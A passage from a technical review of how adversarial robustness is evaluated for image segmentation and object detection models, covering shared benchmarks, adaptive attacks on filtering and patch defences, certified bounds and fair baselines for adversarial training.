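Two of Croce and colleagues' models allow a direct check of how much the pipeline matters, because Halmosi and colleagues re-tested them. They call the models SEA-AT-Tiny and SEA-AT-Small, although the training used PGD and not SEA. Halmosi and colleagues state that they used the trained models supplied by Croce and colleagues, and their description matches two UPerNets in the original paper: 50 epochs, five PGD steps and a robust backbone. These are the results at a nominal budget of 8/255:

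| | Tiny, Croce and colleagues | Tiny, Halmosi and colleagues | Small, Croce and colleagues | Small, Halmosi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy, clean | 92.7 | 92.75 | 93.1 | 93.10 |
| Pixel accuracy, robust | 71.7 | 71.84 | 71.0 | 70.57 |
| mIoU, clean | 75.2 | 72.09 | 76.6 | 73.53 |
| mIoU, robust | 34.6 | 32.79 | 36.4 | 32.66 |
| Absolute drop in mIoU | 40.6 | 39.3 | 40.2 | 40.9 |
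| Retained fraction of mIoU | 46.0% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 44.4% |

The clean pixel accuracies agree to within a tenth of a point, so the models are very likely the same. Comparing the model files would remove the remaining doubt, since Halmosi and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper and the files could have changed between versions.

For the tiny model, Halmosi and colleagues measured a smaller drop with ten attacks than Croce and colleagues did with three. Their robust score is 1.8 points lower, as expected from a larger set of attacks. But their clean score is 3.1 points lower because they process the images differently, so their drop is 1.3 points smaller. Someone who looked only at the drops would conclude that the ten attacks were weaker.

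The robust scores don't show which set of attacks is stronger either. The different image processing affects attacked images as well as clean ones. If the attacks ran at 0.03 instead of 8/255, that alone could have raised the robust score by two or three points. The ten attacks also include only the earlier version of SEA, which lacks MCE-Bal. Its absence probably matters little, because Croce and colleagues' other two losses together brought the tiny model down to 35.2, only 0.6 points above its score under the full SEA.

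The ranking of the two models also reverses between papers. Croce and colleagues found the small model 1.8 points more robust than the tiny one by mIoU, while Halmosi and colleagues found the two practically equal, with the tiny model ahead by 0.13. Using the relative drop doesn't correct for these differences, since the small model retains 47.5% of its clean mIoU in one paper and 44.4% in the other.

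These two groups used the same models, dataset, nominal budget and metric, and their attacks overlap, but their robust mIoU scores still differ by 1.8 points for one model and 3.7 for the other. Scores from papers with less in common will probably differ more, so a difference of two or three points between defences from separate papers is no evidence that one is better.

### SemSegBench and DetecBench

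A shared benchmark removes many of these differences by running every model through the same code. *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, the larger of two recent examples, covers 76 trained segmentation models on four datasets and 61 detectors on two. Anyone can reuse its 6,139 evaluations without running the attacks again. Its code builds on MMSegmentation and MMDetection, so the models share their data loading and metric code.

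The benchmark condenses each model's results under attack into a reliability measure, the lowest score under any of the iterative attacks:

| | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the reliability measure | PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD | BIM, PGD |
| Steps | 20 | 20 |
| ℓ∞ budget | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Score | lowest mIoU | lowest mAP |

For segmentation, the benchmark also measures reliability under attacks with an ℓ2 limit, which allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. Its generalization measure is the lowest score under natural corruptions, such as noise, blur or fog, at a stated severity. Both measures use the worst case instead of an average.

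Under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, almost all the segmentation models failed completely, so the benchmark can't rank ordinary models at that budget beyond showing that they aren't robust. The weaker ℓ2 attacks left enough variation to compare models, and under these attacks the models with better clean scores were also more reliable. Large versions of SegFormer and InternImage kept some of their performance under ℓ2 attacks but not under ℓ∞ attacks.

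Models with transformer backbones were significantly more robust to natural corruptions than convolutional ones. Robustness to corruptions correlated only to a limited extent with robustness to ℓ2 attacks, so robustness to fog and noise doesn't establish robustness to attacks.

For detectors, clean mAP and reliability were only weakly related. A few detectors, including DINO, GLIP and RTMDet, did well on both, but only with large backbones. This finding depends heavily on the attacks used. DetecBench uses general-purpose attacks because many attacks designed for detectors would need adapting to each architecture. Some of the apparent differences in reliability might disappear under all three versions of AFOG, as most did among the transformers that Yahn and colleagues tested.

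*SemSegBench & DetecBench* defends the short, general attacks by arguing that relative performance matters more than absolute performance and that 20 steps are enough to measure relative performance. Gu and colleagues' results contradict the claim about 20 steps for adversarially trained PSPNets, whose ranking still changed between 20 and 100 steps. The argument is more plausible for ordinary models, which make up most of the benchmark, than for defences.

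### The benchmark by Winter and colleagues

Winter and colleagues built a smaller benchmark around published attacks on detectors. They ran all detectors in MMDetection, trained them on COCO and tested them on PASCAL VOC 2007. They chose four attacks with public code: OSFD, which causes errors of any kind; EBAD and CAA, which aim to mislabel objects; and PhantomSponges. They left out patches and physical attacks because these can't be measured in the same way, and they found no recent attack with public code that aims to make objects vanish.

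This design fixes the images, the detectors and the metrics, but not the size of the perturbation. Each attack runs with its own settings, and Winter and colleagues measure the resulting perturbation afterwards. The benchmark therefore compares complete attacks as published, and a larger drop can partly reflect a more visible perturbation. Besides mAP, they report APloc and CSR, which help to distinguish badly placed boxes from wrong labels.

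These are the relative drops in mAP for five of the seven detectors. The model in brackets is the one on which Winter and colleagues computed the perturbation, and CAA always uses YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together:

| Detector and backbone | Clean mAP | CAA, 30 | EBAD, 30 (YOLOv3) | OSFD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (Mask R-CNN) | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1% | 74.5% | 91.3% | 67.3% | 16.0% |
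| DETR, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 89.8% | 18.4% |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 99.4% | 10.9% |
| YOLOX, CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 76.1% | 19.1% |
| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 40.2% | 2.3% |

CAA and EBAD were optimised on YOLOv3 and damage it badly, but they do little damage to the newer detectors. OSFD distorts a network's internal features instead of targeting its final output. It transfers far better to the newer detectors, and only DINO shows any resistance to it.

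Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors, but the table supports this only for DINO, which also has the largest backbone and the best clean score. DETR is a transformer too, and OSFD removes about 90% of its mAP. Mask R-CNN has a transformer backbone and loses 85.5% even when the perturbation comes from the convolutional YOLOv3. DINO's largest loss, 40.2%, comes from perturbations computed on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone belongs to the same Swin family. Similarity between source and target may explain the results better than a general resistance of transformers.

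DINO and YOLOX also served only as targets of transferred perturbations, never of white-box attacks, so their good scores are weak evidence of robustness.

### Training on a mixture of attacks

Winter and colleagues then used the attacks for defence. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 on attacked images and tested it against the same collection of attacks:

| Images used for fine-tuning | Clean mAP | CAA, 30 | EBAD, 50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges | Lowest |
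|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 | 8.3 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 | 53.5 |
| EBAD, 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 | 49.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 | 64.8 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% EBAD | 71.9 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 67.2 | 67.1 | 65.2 |

A detector trained only on OSFD remains weak against strong EBAD perturbations, and one trained only on EBAD remains weak against OSFD. Training on a mixture avoids both weaknesses, and the mixture with 75% OSFD loses only 2.8 points on clean images. The mixtures also do better than OSFD training against CAA and PhantomSponges, which were not part of the training. Replacing attacked training images with clean ones, so that only a quarter carried CAA perturbations, gained the detector only about two points on clean images and reduced its mAP under OSFD from 53 to 23.

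The high scores call for caution because the test perturbations were probably not computed on the fine-tuned detectors. The detector trained on EBAD has an mAP of 70.0 under a weaker setting of EBAD, higher than its clean score of 68.7. An effective white-box attack should not improve a detector. Fine-tuning on clean images alone also raised mAP under the same setting, from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to training on images more like those in the test. Reusing perturbations computed on the original YOLOv3 to test the fine-tuned detectors would explain both results at least as well.

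If so, the table measures resistance to transferred perturbations and can't be compared with the white-box results of Li and colleagues, whose adversarially trained SSDs kept an AP50 of about 20 on the same dataset. The finding that a mixture covers more attacks than any single one is still useful, but it needs confirming with attacks recomputed on each trained detector.

Nguyen and colleagues' survey of attacks on detectors also includes a large-scale evaluation. Winter and colleagues see it as further evidence that methods from different papers are hard to compare without a standard.

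### What a fixed set of attacks leaves open

Running every defence through the same attacks makes the scores comparable, but the attacks may be too weak for some of the defences. The robust UPerNet scores nine points higher in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* than under SEA. If another defence scored the same under both, the benchmark would understate its advantage over the UPerNet by nine points. If a defence masks its gradients, a fixed set of gradient-based attacks, including SEA, could overstate its robustness by far more.

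Developers can also tune a defence to a known set of attacks without intending to cheat. They may train on the benchmark's attacks, or try several versions of a defence and keep the one with the best benchmark score. Winter and colleagues' results show how misleading this could be. If their benchmark had contained only the two mislabelling attacks, training on EBAD would have looked clearly better than training on OSFD, with a lowest score of 66.0 compared with 53.5. The EBAD-trained detector's weakness appears only in the OSFD test, where its score falls to 49.4.

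Benchmark maintainers can add new attacks or keep some attacks secret until a defence is final. Each new attack makes the earlier scores out of date, so the maintainers have to run it on every model already listed. They can do this for DDC-AT and RobustDet, whose trained models are public. The 17.0 for SegPGD-AT will keep its asterisk because it can't be updated without the original model.

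## Testing defences that filter, mask or smooth the input

Some defences change the image before the model receives it, so they can protect an existing model without retraining it. Compression and denoising discard fine detail, aiming to remove the perturbation with it. Purification redraws the image with a generative model. DiffPure, the best-known example, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. Patch-removal methods search for a suspicious region and blank it or paint over it.

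If f is the model and g is the filter, the defended system is f(g(x)). Perturbations computed on f alone are only transfer attacks on this system, so a high score against them is weak evidence of robustness. For example, an attacker who knows that the filter compresses the image can use coarser perturbations that survive compression. The attacked system should also include any component meant to recognise attacks, such as RobustDet's discriminator.

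### Attacking the whole system

An adaptive attack raises the loss of f(g(x + δ)), so it needs the gradient through both the filter g and the model f. Many filters include a step without a useful derivative. For example, JPEG compression rounds numbers, and the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD would make no progress. Athalye and colleagues' solution, BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), runs the real filter to get the prediction but replaces its derivative with that of a similar, smooth function. If the filter barely changes the image, the attack can treat it as the identity function when computing the gradient. A poor replacement makes the attack weaker, but any success is still valid because the score comes from the real filter.

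Sometimes a filter blocks the gradient only because of how it is coded. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes significantly higher accuracy under white-box attack to "in-place operations" in its filter. These operations overwrite stored values that the gradient computation needs. An attacker could rewrite the code to keep those values without changing the filter's output, so this part of the accuracy gain isn't robustness.

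Diffusion-based defences are hard to test in practice because computing a gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Attacks can compute the gradient in segments, which needs less memory but takes longer. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), attacks of this kind have broken diffusion-based defences for images. *ADBM* (2024) found that earlier tests of DiffPure had been insufficient, even the adaptive ones.

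Many filters are also random, so the same image gives a different gradient each time. The attack should then follow the average gradient, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT). As *VideoPure* (2025) gives it, with F as the whole defended system,

$$\nabla_{x}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(F(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{x}L(F(x),y)\big].$$

The attack averages the gradient over a limited number of the filter's random draws, and too few can make a defence look strong. Suppose the gradient for one colour value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then has the right sign only 58% of the time, the mean of 25 draws 84%, and the mean of 100 draws 98%.

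Randomness affects the scoring as well. *Keep It Real* (2025) shows visibly different diffusion outputs for one input image and notes that a classifier can fail on some of them without any attack. If an evaluator keeps the perturbation with the lowest score on a single run, that score may be low partly because of the random draw. The evaluator should score the chosen perturbation again with new random draws, and average the clean score over several runs too.

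Finally, the evaluator has to check that a longer attack wouldn't do more damage. *ADBM* repeated its attack three times on 512 test images and found that neither more steps nor more draws raised the success rate. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) also uses 512 images, because adaptive attacks are slow. In *Keep It Real*, one successful attack on a purifier took two days on two A100 processors. All three papers tested classifiers. For COCO mAP, 512 images would contain hardly any examples of the rarest classes, so an evaluator with limited computing time might do better to report results for a few common classes.

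Adversarial images made against the undefended model are still worth testing on the defended one, since a real attacker could use them. The robust score is the lower of the scores under these transferred images and under the adaptive attack. If the adaptive attack does less damage than the transferred images, its gradient is probably unusable.

### Eleven patch defences in one benchmark

Zheng, Sun and colleagues ran the largest comparison of defences against patches in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (ICCV 2025). They used 13 attacks on 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, and placed these on photographs from COCO and INRIA-Person, a pedestrian dataset, to produce 94,000 images. They then tested 11 defences with four metrics: AP50 for the person class, attack success rate, time per image, and how well the defence located the patch, measured by mIoU.

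Nine of the defences are empirical, meaning they come without a proof. These are their results across all detectors against patches meant to hide people. Without a defence, the mean AP50 was 30.74.

| Defence | Approach | Mean AP50 | Lowest AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | generative model | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | patch segmentation | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | patch detection | 75.94 | 46.93 |
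| LGS | smooths areas of intense pixel variation | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Adyolo | patch detection | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | patch segmentation | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | looks for high entropy | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | looks for over-activated features | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | diffusion model | 56.23 | 11.98 |

The top three defences have almost the same mean, but their lowest scores, which matter more against an attacker, differ by up to 15 points.

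Some earlier papers judged patch defences by how accurately they located the patch, but Zheng and colleagues show that this can give the wrong ranking. NAPGuard located patches far better than any other defence, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, had the lowest attack success rate. Under the T-SEA patch attack, PAD and SAC produced masks with nearly the same mIoU (23.9 and 21.2), yet person AP50 was 73.6 with PAD and 48.8 with SAC. PAD's masks tend to extend into the background, while SAC's tend to be small. IoU penalizes both errors, but leaving part of the patch visible probably harms the detector more than masking some of the background.

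Zheng and colleagues recommend the AP of the attacked class instead, because it agreed closely with defence performance. This agreement is expected, since they measured defence performance by attack success, which, like AP, is calculated from the detector's output. Their more useful finding is that patch location accuracy can't replace either AP or attack success.

### Natural-looking patches

Some attacks use a generative model to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog. Zheng and colleagues report that most defences fail against two of these attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, because person AP50 hardly rises when the defence is switched on:

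| Patch | No defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | 52.37 | 68.36 | 74.36 | 72.32 |
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 48.79 | 73.55 | 79.21 | 68.03 |
| GNAP, natural-looking | 73.48 | 73.47 | 83.15 | 81.26 | 80.50 |
| DM-NAP, natural-looking | 71.23 | 71.42 | 84.59 | 74.01 | 81.32 |

SAC misses the natural-looking patches almost completely, with a mask mIoU of 0.07 for GNAP and 1.32 for DM-NAP. But the gains are also small because the patches are weak, and an undefended detector still has an AP50 above 70 against them. Every defended score in the table except NAPGuard's under DM-NAP is higher under these patches than under the conspicuous ones, so the conspicuous patches are still more dangerous by robust score.

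Zheng and colleagues attribute the missed patches to the data distribution. In their account, conspicuous patches are statistically similar to one another and natural-looking ones are less similar to them, so a defence trained on conspicuous patches doesn't detect the natural-looking ones. The usual explanation was that defences detect high frequencies, meaning abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and that these are less apparent in natural-looking patches. However, the researchers found little difference in high frequencies between the two kinds.

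Retraining three defences on the new dataset raised their AP50 by 15.09 points on average, which supports this explanation. NAPGuard improved from 71.37 to 85.71 under DM-NAP. The average includes one extreme result, SAC's rise from 4.17 to 71.29 against AdvCloak, a patch left out of the training data. Without that result, the average gain is 12.5 points.

### When the attacker knows about the patch defence

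Zheng and colleagues describe their dataset as a white-box, worst-case test, but they computed its patches on undefended detectors. The results above for defended systems therefore come from transfer attacks. In a separate experiment, they adapted the attacks to each defence and concluded that such attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. SAC was easy to bypass, but PAD was largely unaffected.

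Their explanations for the differences matter as much as the ranking. They say PAD holds up because the segmentation model it relies on, SAM, is complex, which makes gradients hard to optimise, and that DIFFender does better than NutNet because its randomness complicates the attack. Both are familiar causes of gradient masking. A stronger attack that uses a substitute for SAM's gradient or more random draws might break either defence, so these results don't show that either is robust.

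Zheng and colleagues offer a more convincing reason for Zmask and Jedi, which is that both look for properties that most effective patches share, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. *SpaNN* (2025), which introduces another patch detector, found the same trade-off in its adaptive test, where patches that escaped detection did less damage. But the patches adapted to SpaNN also escaped a detection version of Jedi far more often than adaptive patches had in Jedi's own paper, so Jedi's earlier test was evidently too weak.

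*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tested a defence called ASD on the transformer detector RF-DETR. Under the AdvPatch attack, AP50 was 72.74 without ASD and 89.24 with it. A gain like this measures robustness to an attacker who knows about the defence only if the evaluator recomputes the patch with the defence in place, a step that evaluators of current detectors can still overlook.

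### Patch size, position and the objects counted

An ℓ∞ budget applies in the same way to every image, but a patch's size, shape, position and number of copies can each change AP. Zheng and colleagues found that defences locate larger patches more easily but are less effective at preserving the detection of people. One likely reason is that removing a large patch also removes much of the person. The number of patches mattered less. Increasing it from one to three T-SEA patches lowered YOLOv3's AP50 from 87.4 to 82.1 with NutNet and from 61.9 to 57.3 with SAC.

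A plain grey square lowers AP if it covers part of an object. A paper should therefore report a control with a harmless patch of the same size and in the same place as the adversarial one. If a detector scores 90 on clean images, 80 with grey squares and 35 with adversarial patches, covering the objects accounts for 10 of the 55 lost points. The control also sets a realistic target for patch removal, because a defence that blanked out every patch would only bring the score back to about 80.

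The score also depends on which people are included. Suppose each image contains ten people, two of them with patches, and the detector misses only those two. Recall is 80% over all ten people but zero over the people with patches. Including everyone can make a defence look strong mainly because most people were never attacked. A paper should report both numbers, since a patch can also affect the detection of people nearby.

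In physical tests, distance, angle and light also affect the results. Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches and found that AP rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved away to 9 metres. When the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, AP under the defences was 30–50% lower than at other angles. An average over all positions can therefore hide those where AP is lowest. It is also hard to photograph two patches under exactly the same conditions, so a change in light between photographs could make one patch seem more effective.

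*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using the driving simulator CARLA. It places each attack's pattern on the same simulated vehicle or person and repeats the same scenes under settings that include ten kinds of weather, eight horizontal camera angles and five distances. This gives 7,200 images per attack. The controls are the same scenes without a pattern and with random noise. The benchmark covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors.

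Lian and colleagues prefer recall to mAP because an attack that hides objects makes the detector miss them, which directly lowers recall. However, recall would not account for false boxes. Their "attack success rate" is the relative drop in the chosen metric, so it isn't comparable with rates that count objects.

Average recall fell by up to 50% for vehicles but by less than 20% for people. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because the vehicle attacks were designed for three-dimensional objects, whereas most attacks on people use flat patches that work only from certain angles. Many attacks also did less damage than their original papers reported. But the benchmark reused patterns from earlier work instead of recomputing them for each of the 48 detectors, so newer detectors may again have done well only because old attacks transfer poorly. The benchmark tests detectors without added defences,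 though its controlled scenes would be well suited to testing patch removal.

### The cost on clean images

A filter changes clean images too. If C is the clean score and R the robust score, the total loss from adding a defence and then attacking it has two parts:

$$C_{\text{undefended}}-R_{\text{defended}}=\underbrace{(C_{\text{undefended}}-C_{\text{defended}})}_{\text{clean cost}}+\underbrace{(C_{\text{defended}}-R_{\text{defended}})}_{\text{absolute drop}}.$$

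The absolute drop has to be measured from the defended system's own clean score. Measuring it from the undefended model's clean score would count the loss caused by the filter as part of the attack's effect. The paper should also report the undefended clean score, so that readers can see how much the filter lowers performance on clean images.

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence that adds random noise to many copies of the image and combines the detections. The defence cut YOLOv3's AP50 on clean images from 48.66 to 31.93. An attack on the defended detector then lowered recall by only 1.1%, which would look like near-perfect robustness if reported without the clean loss.

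A defence can even lower a detector's accuracy under attack. Of the detectors Zheng and colleagues tested, YOLOv7 resisted the patches best, with a mean AP50 of 65.14 without a defence. NutNet lowered this to 63.66 and DIFFender to 56.53, presumably because they removed useful parts of the image along with the patches. In the physical tests, PAD sometimes misidentified people as patches and removed them.

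Some defences raise an alarm and make no prediction when they suspect an attack. DetectorGuard, one of the two certified defences in the benchmark, did this on 5.2% of clean PASCAL VOC images in an earlier test with the detector YOLOR. Its clean AP50 of 93.0 should therefore be reported with the false alarm rate. Running time should be reported too, since PAD, for example, takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too long for a car.

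### Certified scores as lower bounds

Robust scores are upper bounds. A certificate gives a lower bound: it proves that the system can't do worse than a certain score, whatever the attacker tries within the threat model. Together they bracket the true robustness:

$$\text{certified score}\;\le\;\text{score under the worst possible attack}\;\le\;\text{robust score}.$$

This holds only if both ends use the same system, images, metric and threat model.

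Chiang and colleagues certify detectors by median smoothing. They add random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.25 (on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1) to 2,000 copies of an image, run the detector on each, and take the median of every box coordinate. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below ε can move this median only so far. It stays between the percentiles

$$\underline{p}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\overline{p}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

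of the coordinates found on the noisy copies of the clean image, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.36, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If the detector places the left edge of a box at nearly the same position in most of the copies, the attacker can hardly move it. The evaluation takes the worst box that these limits allow, and certifies it if its IoU with the true box is still above 0.5 and its label can't change.

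YOLOv3 had a certified AP50 of 4.21, against a clean 31.93 for the same smoothed system. Since the attack barely lowered recall, the true value could lie almost anywhere in the gap of about 27 points between them. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the certificate is probably quite loose. The attack may also be weak, because it averaged only five random draws per gradient. The budget is very small. An ℓ2 change of 0.36, spread evenly over a colour image of 416 by 416 pixels, moves each value by about an eighth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

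For segmentation, Fischer and colleagues applied smoothing to each pixel in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021). The smoothed model gives a pixel the class that it receives most often under noise, provided that its probability exceeds a threshold τ. Otherwise the model abstains. Every labelled pixel keeps its class under any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm up to

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

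With σ = 0.25, raising τ from 0.75 to 0.9 increases the certified radius from 0.17 to 0.32, but the model abstains on more pixels. The guarantee is also statistical, and a Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, so an error rate of one in a thousand per pixel would allow about 2,000 false certificates. Fischer and colleagues' algorithm therefore limits the chance of even one false certificate in the whole image.

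Leaving abstentions out of the score can inflate the IoU. Suppose 100 pixels show a person, 80 of them are certified as "person", and the model abstains on the other 20 and on 50 pixels of road. Without the abstentions, the IoU is 100%. In the worst case, however, the model misses the 20 person pixels and labels the 50 road pixels "person", so the certified IoU is 80/150, or 53%.

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) certify robustness without noisy copies of the image. They build networks whose output can change by at most L times the change in the input, so flipping a pixel whose class has a clear lead takes a perturbation of at least a certain size. Because the attacker has a single budget, ε, for the whole image, they sort the pixels from easiest to hardest to flip and count how many can flip before the sum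 of their squared minimum sizes exceeds ε². If every pixel needed a perturbation of 0.01, a budget of 1 could flip at most 10,000 pixels, about 1% of a 1024 by 1024 image.

This takes less than 0.1 seconds per image of that size, and the method also gives bounds on class IoU. The bound is pessimistic because it includes output changes that no input could produce. But it applies to the same network and metric as an ordinary ℓ2 attack, so the true worst case lies between the two results.

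*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies detectors against a patch of unknown size and position. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and, for each line, blanks one side and then the other. The detector runs on all 120 resulting images, at least some of which no longer contain the patch. An object counts as certified if, for every permitted patch position, one of these patch-free images yields a box good enough to survive the removal of duplicates.

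The certified recall is the share of all true objects that pass. For a square patch covering 1% of the image, it depends heavily on position:

| Detector and dataset | Clean AP50, undefended | Clean AP50, defended | Patch far away | Patch close | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, PASCAL VOC | 94.3 | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| Swin, PASCAL VOC | 93.9 | 92.6 | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
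| YOLOR, COCO | 70.3 | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| Swin, COCO | 69.6 | 68.9 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |

Xiang and colleagues set the detectors to a clean recall of 80% on PASCAL VOC and 60% on COCO, so certified recall could not exceed those values. The certificate requires only some overlap between the final box and the object. Some of the low recall for patches on the object is unavoidable, because a patch can cover a small object completely and no defence could then detect it. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, a 1% patch measures about 43 by 43 pixels.

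Zheng and colleagues later tested ObjectSeeker with one T-SEA patch and measured a person AP50 of 69.16 on YOLOv3 and 71.45 on Faster R-CNN. NutNet and PAD scored about 85 or more in the same test, and Zheng and colleagues call such empirical defences superior. But the patches weren't adapted to any of the defences, and only ObjectSeeker has a certificate that would still hold against an adapted attack. ObjectSeeker's AP50 under attack is roughly 50 points higher than its certified recall of about 20% for patches on the object, but this gap is only a rough indication because the two tests used different detectors, images and metrics.

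## Designing fair baselines and a complete results table

A baseline measures what the score would be without the proposed defence and with everything else equal. That includes the architecture, the backbone and its pre-training, the training data, the image resolution, the training length, the number of attack steps per training image, the test attack, and the effort spent tuning each model. If any of these differs, the gap between the two scores reflects that difference as well as the effect of the defence.

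### Three training methods and one backbone

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC with plain adversarial training and with MTD and CWAT, two published refinements of it. They trained each version once from an ordinary backbone with the usual settings, and once with their own recipe from a robust backbone, meaning one already adversarially trained on the ImageNet classification dataset. These are the AP50 results on clean images and under the classification attack at 8/255:

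| Training method | Ordinary backbone, clean | Ordinary backbone, attacked | Robust backbone and new recipe, clean | Robust backbone and new recipe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 58.5 | 19.0 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 70.0 | 30.8 |
| CWAT | 58.2 | 19.1 | 69.0 | 32.2 |

The new backbone and recipe add about 13 points under attack with every method. CWAT adds at most 0.1 points to plain adversarial training, and MTD scores slightly below it. The only sign of a benefit is on SSD, an older detector, where CWAT with the new recipe scores 27.7 and plain adversarial training scores 25.2.

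If a researcher had combined MTD with the robust backbone and compared it with the published form of CWAT, they would have reported an 11.7-point gain for MTD. Yet plain adversarial training with the same backbone scores 1.4 points higher than MTD.

The recipe has two parts besides the backbone. It cuts the backbone's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, to a tenth of the usual value. It also replaces the usual optimiser, SGD, with AdamW. Li and colleagues varied these parts separately, using plain adversarial training throughout:

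| Backbone at the start | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from ImageNet | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary, from a detector trained on clean PASCAL VOC images | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| The same | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust, from ImageNet | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| The same | SGD | one tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| The same | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
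| The same | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| The same | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

With SGD at the full learning rate, the robust backbone alone raises the score from 19.0 to 29.0. The lower learning rate then adds 2.1 points and AdamW another 1.1, so the backbone accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. The 19.0 baseline is fairer than the weaker ordinary backbone in the top row, against which the robust backbone's contribution would be 13.3 points instead of 10.0.

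These shares depend on the order of the changes. Switching to AdamW before lowering the learning rate cuts the score from 29.0 to 21.2, presumably because large updates overwrite the features that made the backbone robust. With AdamW at the full learning rate, the robust backbone is only 1.2 points better than an ordinary one. A researcher who used those settings for both backbones to keep the comparison fair would conclude that robust pre-training hardly matters.

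Identical settings can therefore be unfair. It is better to try the same number of settings for each method, choose its best one on images held out from the training data, and report that number. Li and colleagues' comparison is incomplete because they don't report results for an ordinary backbone with the lower learning rate.

The detector with a frozen backbone still scores 30.0, so most of the robustness comes from pre-training on ImageNet. Li and colleagues suggest that a perturbation grows as it passes through the network's layers, so suppressing it early is important. To test this, they split an image classifier into two halves with about the same number of parameters and adversarially trained one half while keeping the other fixed. Accuracy under PGD at 4/255 was 38.6% after training the early half and 9.9% after training the late half. This supports their explanation, though only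 for a classifier.

Measured robustness also depends on which adversarially trained weights the backbone starts from. Li and colleagues tried two published sets of weights for a ConvNeXt-T backbone, both adversarially trained on ImageNet. On COCO at 4/255, Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 29.8 with one and 32.4 with the other. That 2.6-point gap would be enough to make a new defence look successful, so the defended model and its baseline should start from the same pretrained weights.

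### One idea, gains of 61, 6 and 0 points

In segmentation, Croce and colleagues use the name PIR-AT for adversarial training that starts from a robust ImageNet backbone. They compared it with adversarial training from an ordinary backbone and kept the other training settings fixed for each architecture and dataset. These are their mIoUs for UPerNet on PASCAL VOC under the SEA ensemble:

| Backbone at the start | Attack steps in training | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
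|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust (PIR-AT) | 2 | 50 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust (PIR-AT) | 5 | 50 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

At 4/255, PIR-AT scores 60.7 points higher than ordinary adversarial training with two attack steps and 50 epochs, because the ordinary version fails completely at those settings. With five steps and 50 epochs, the lead is 5.9 points. If the ordinary version trains for 300 epochs instead of 50, the lead is 0.1 points, and at 8/255 the ordinary version is slightly ahead.

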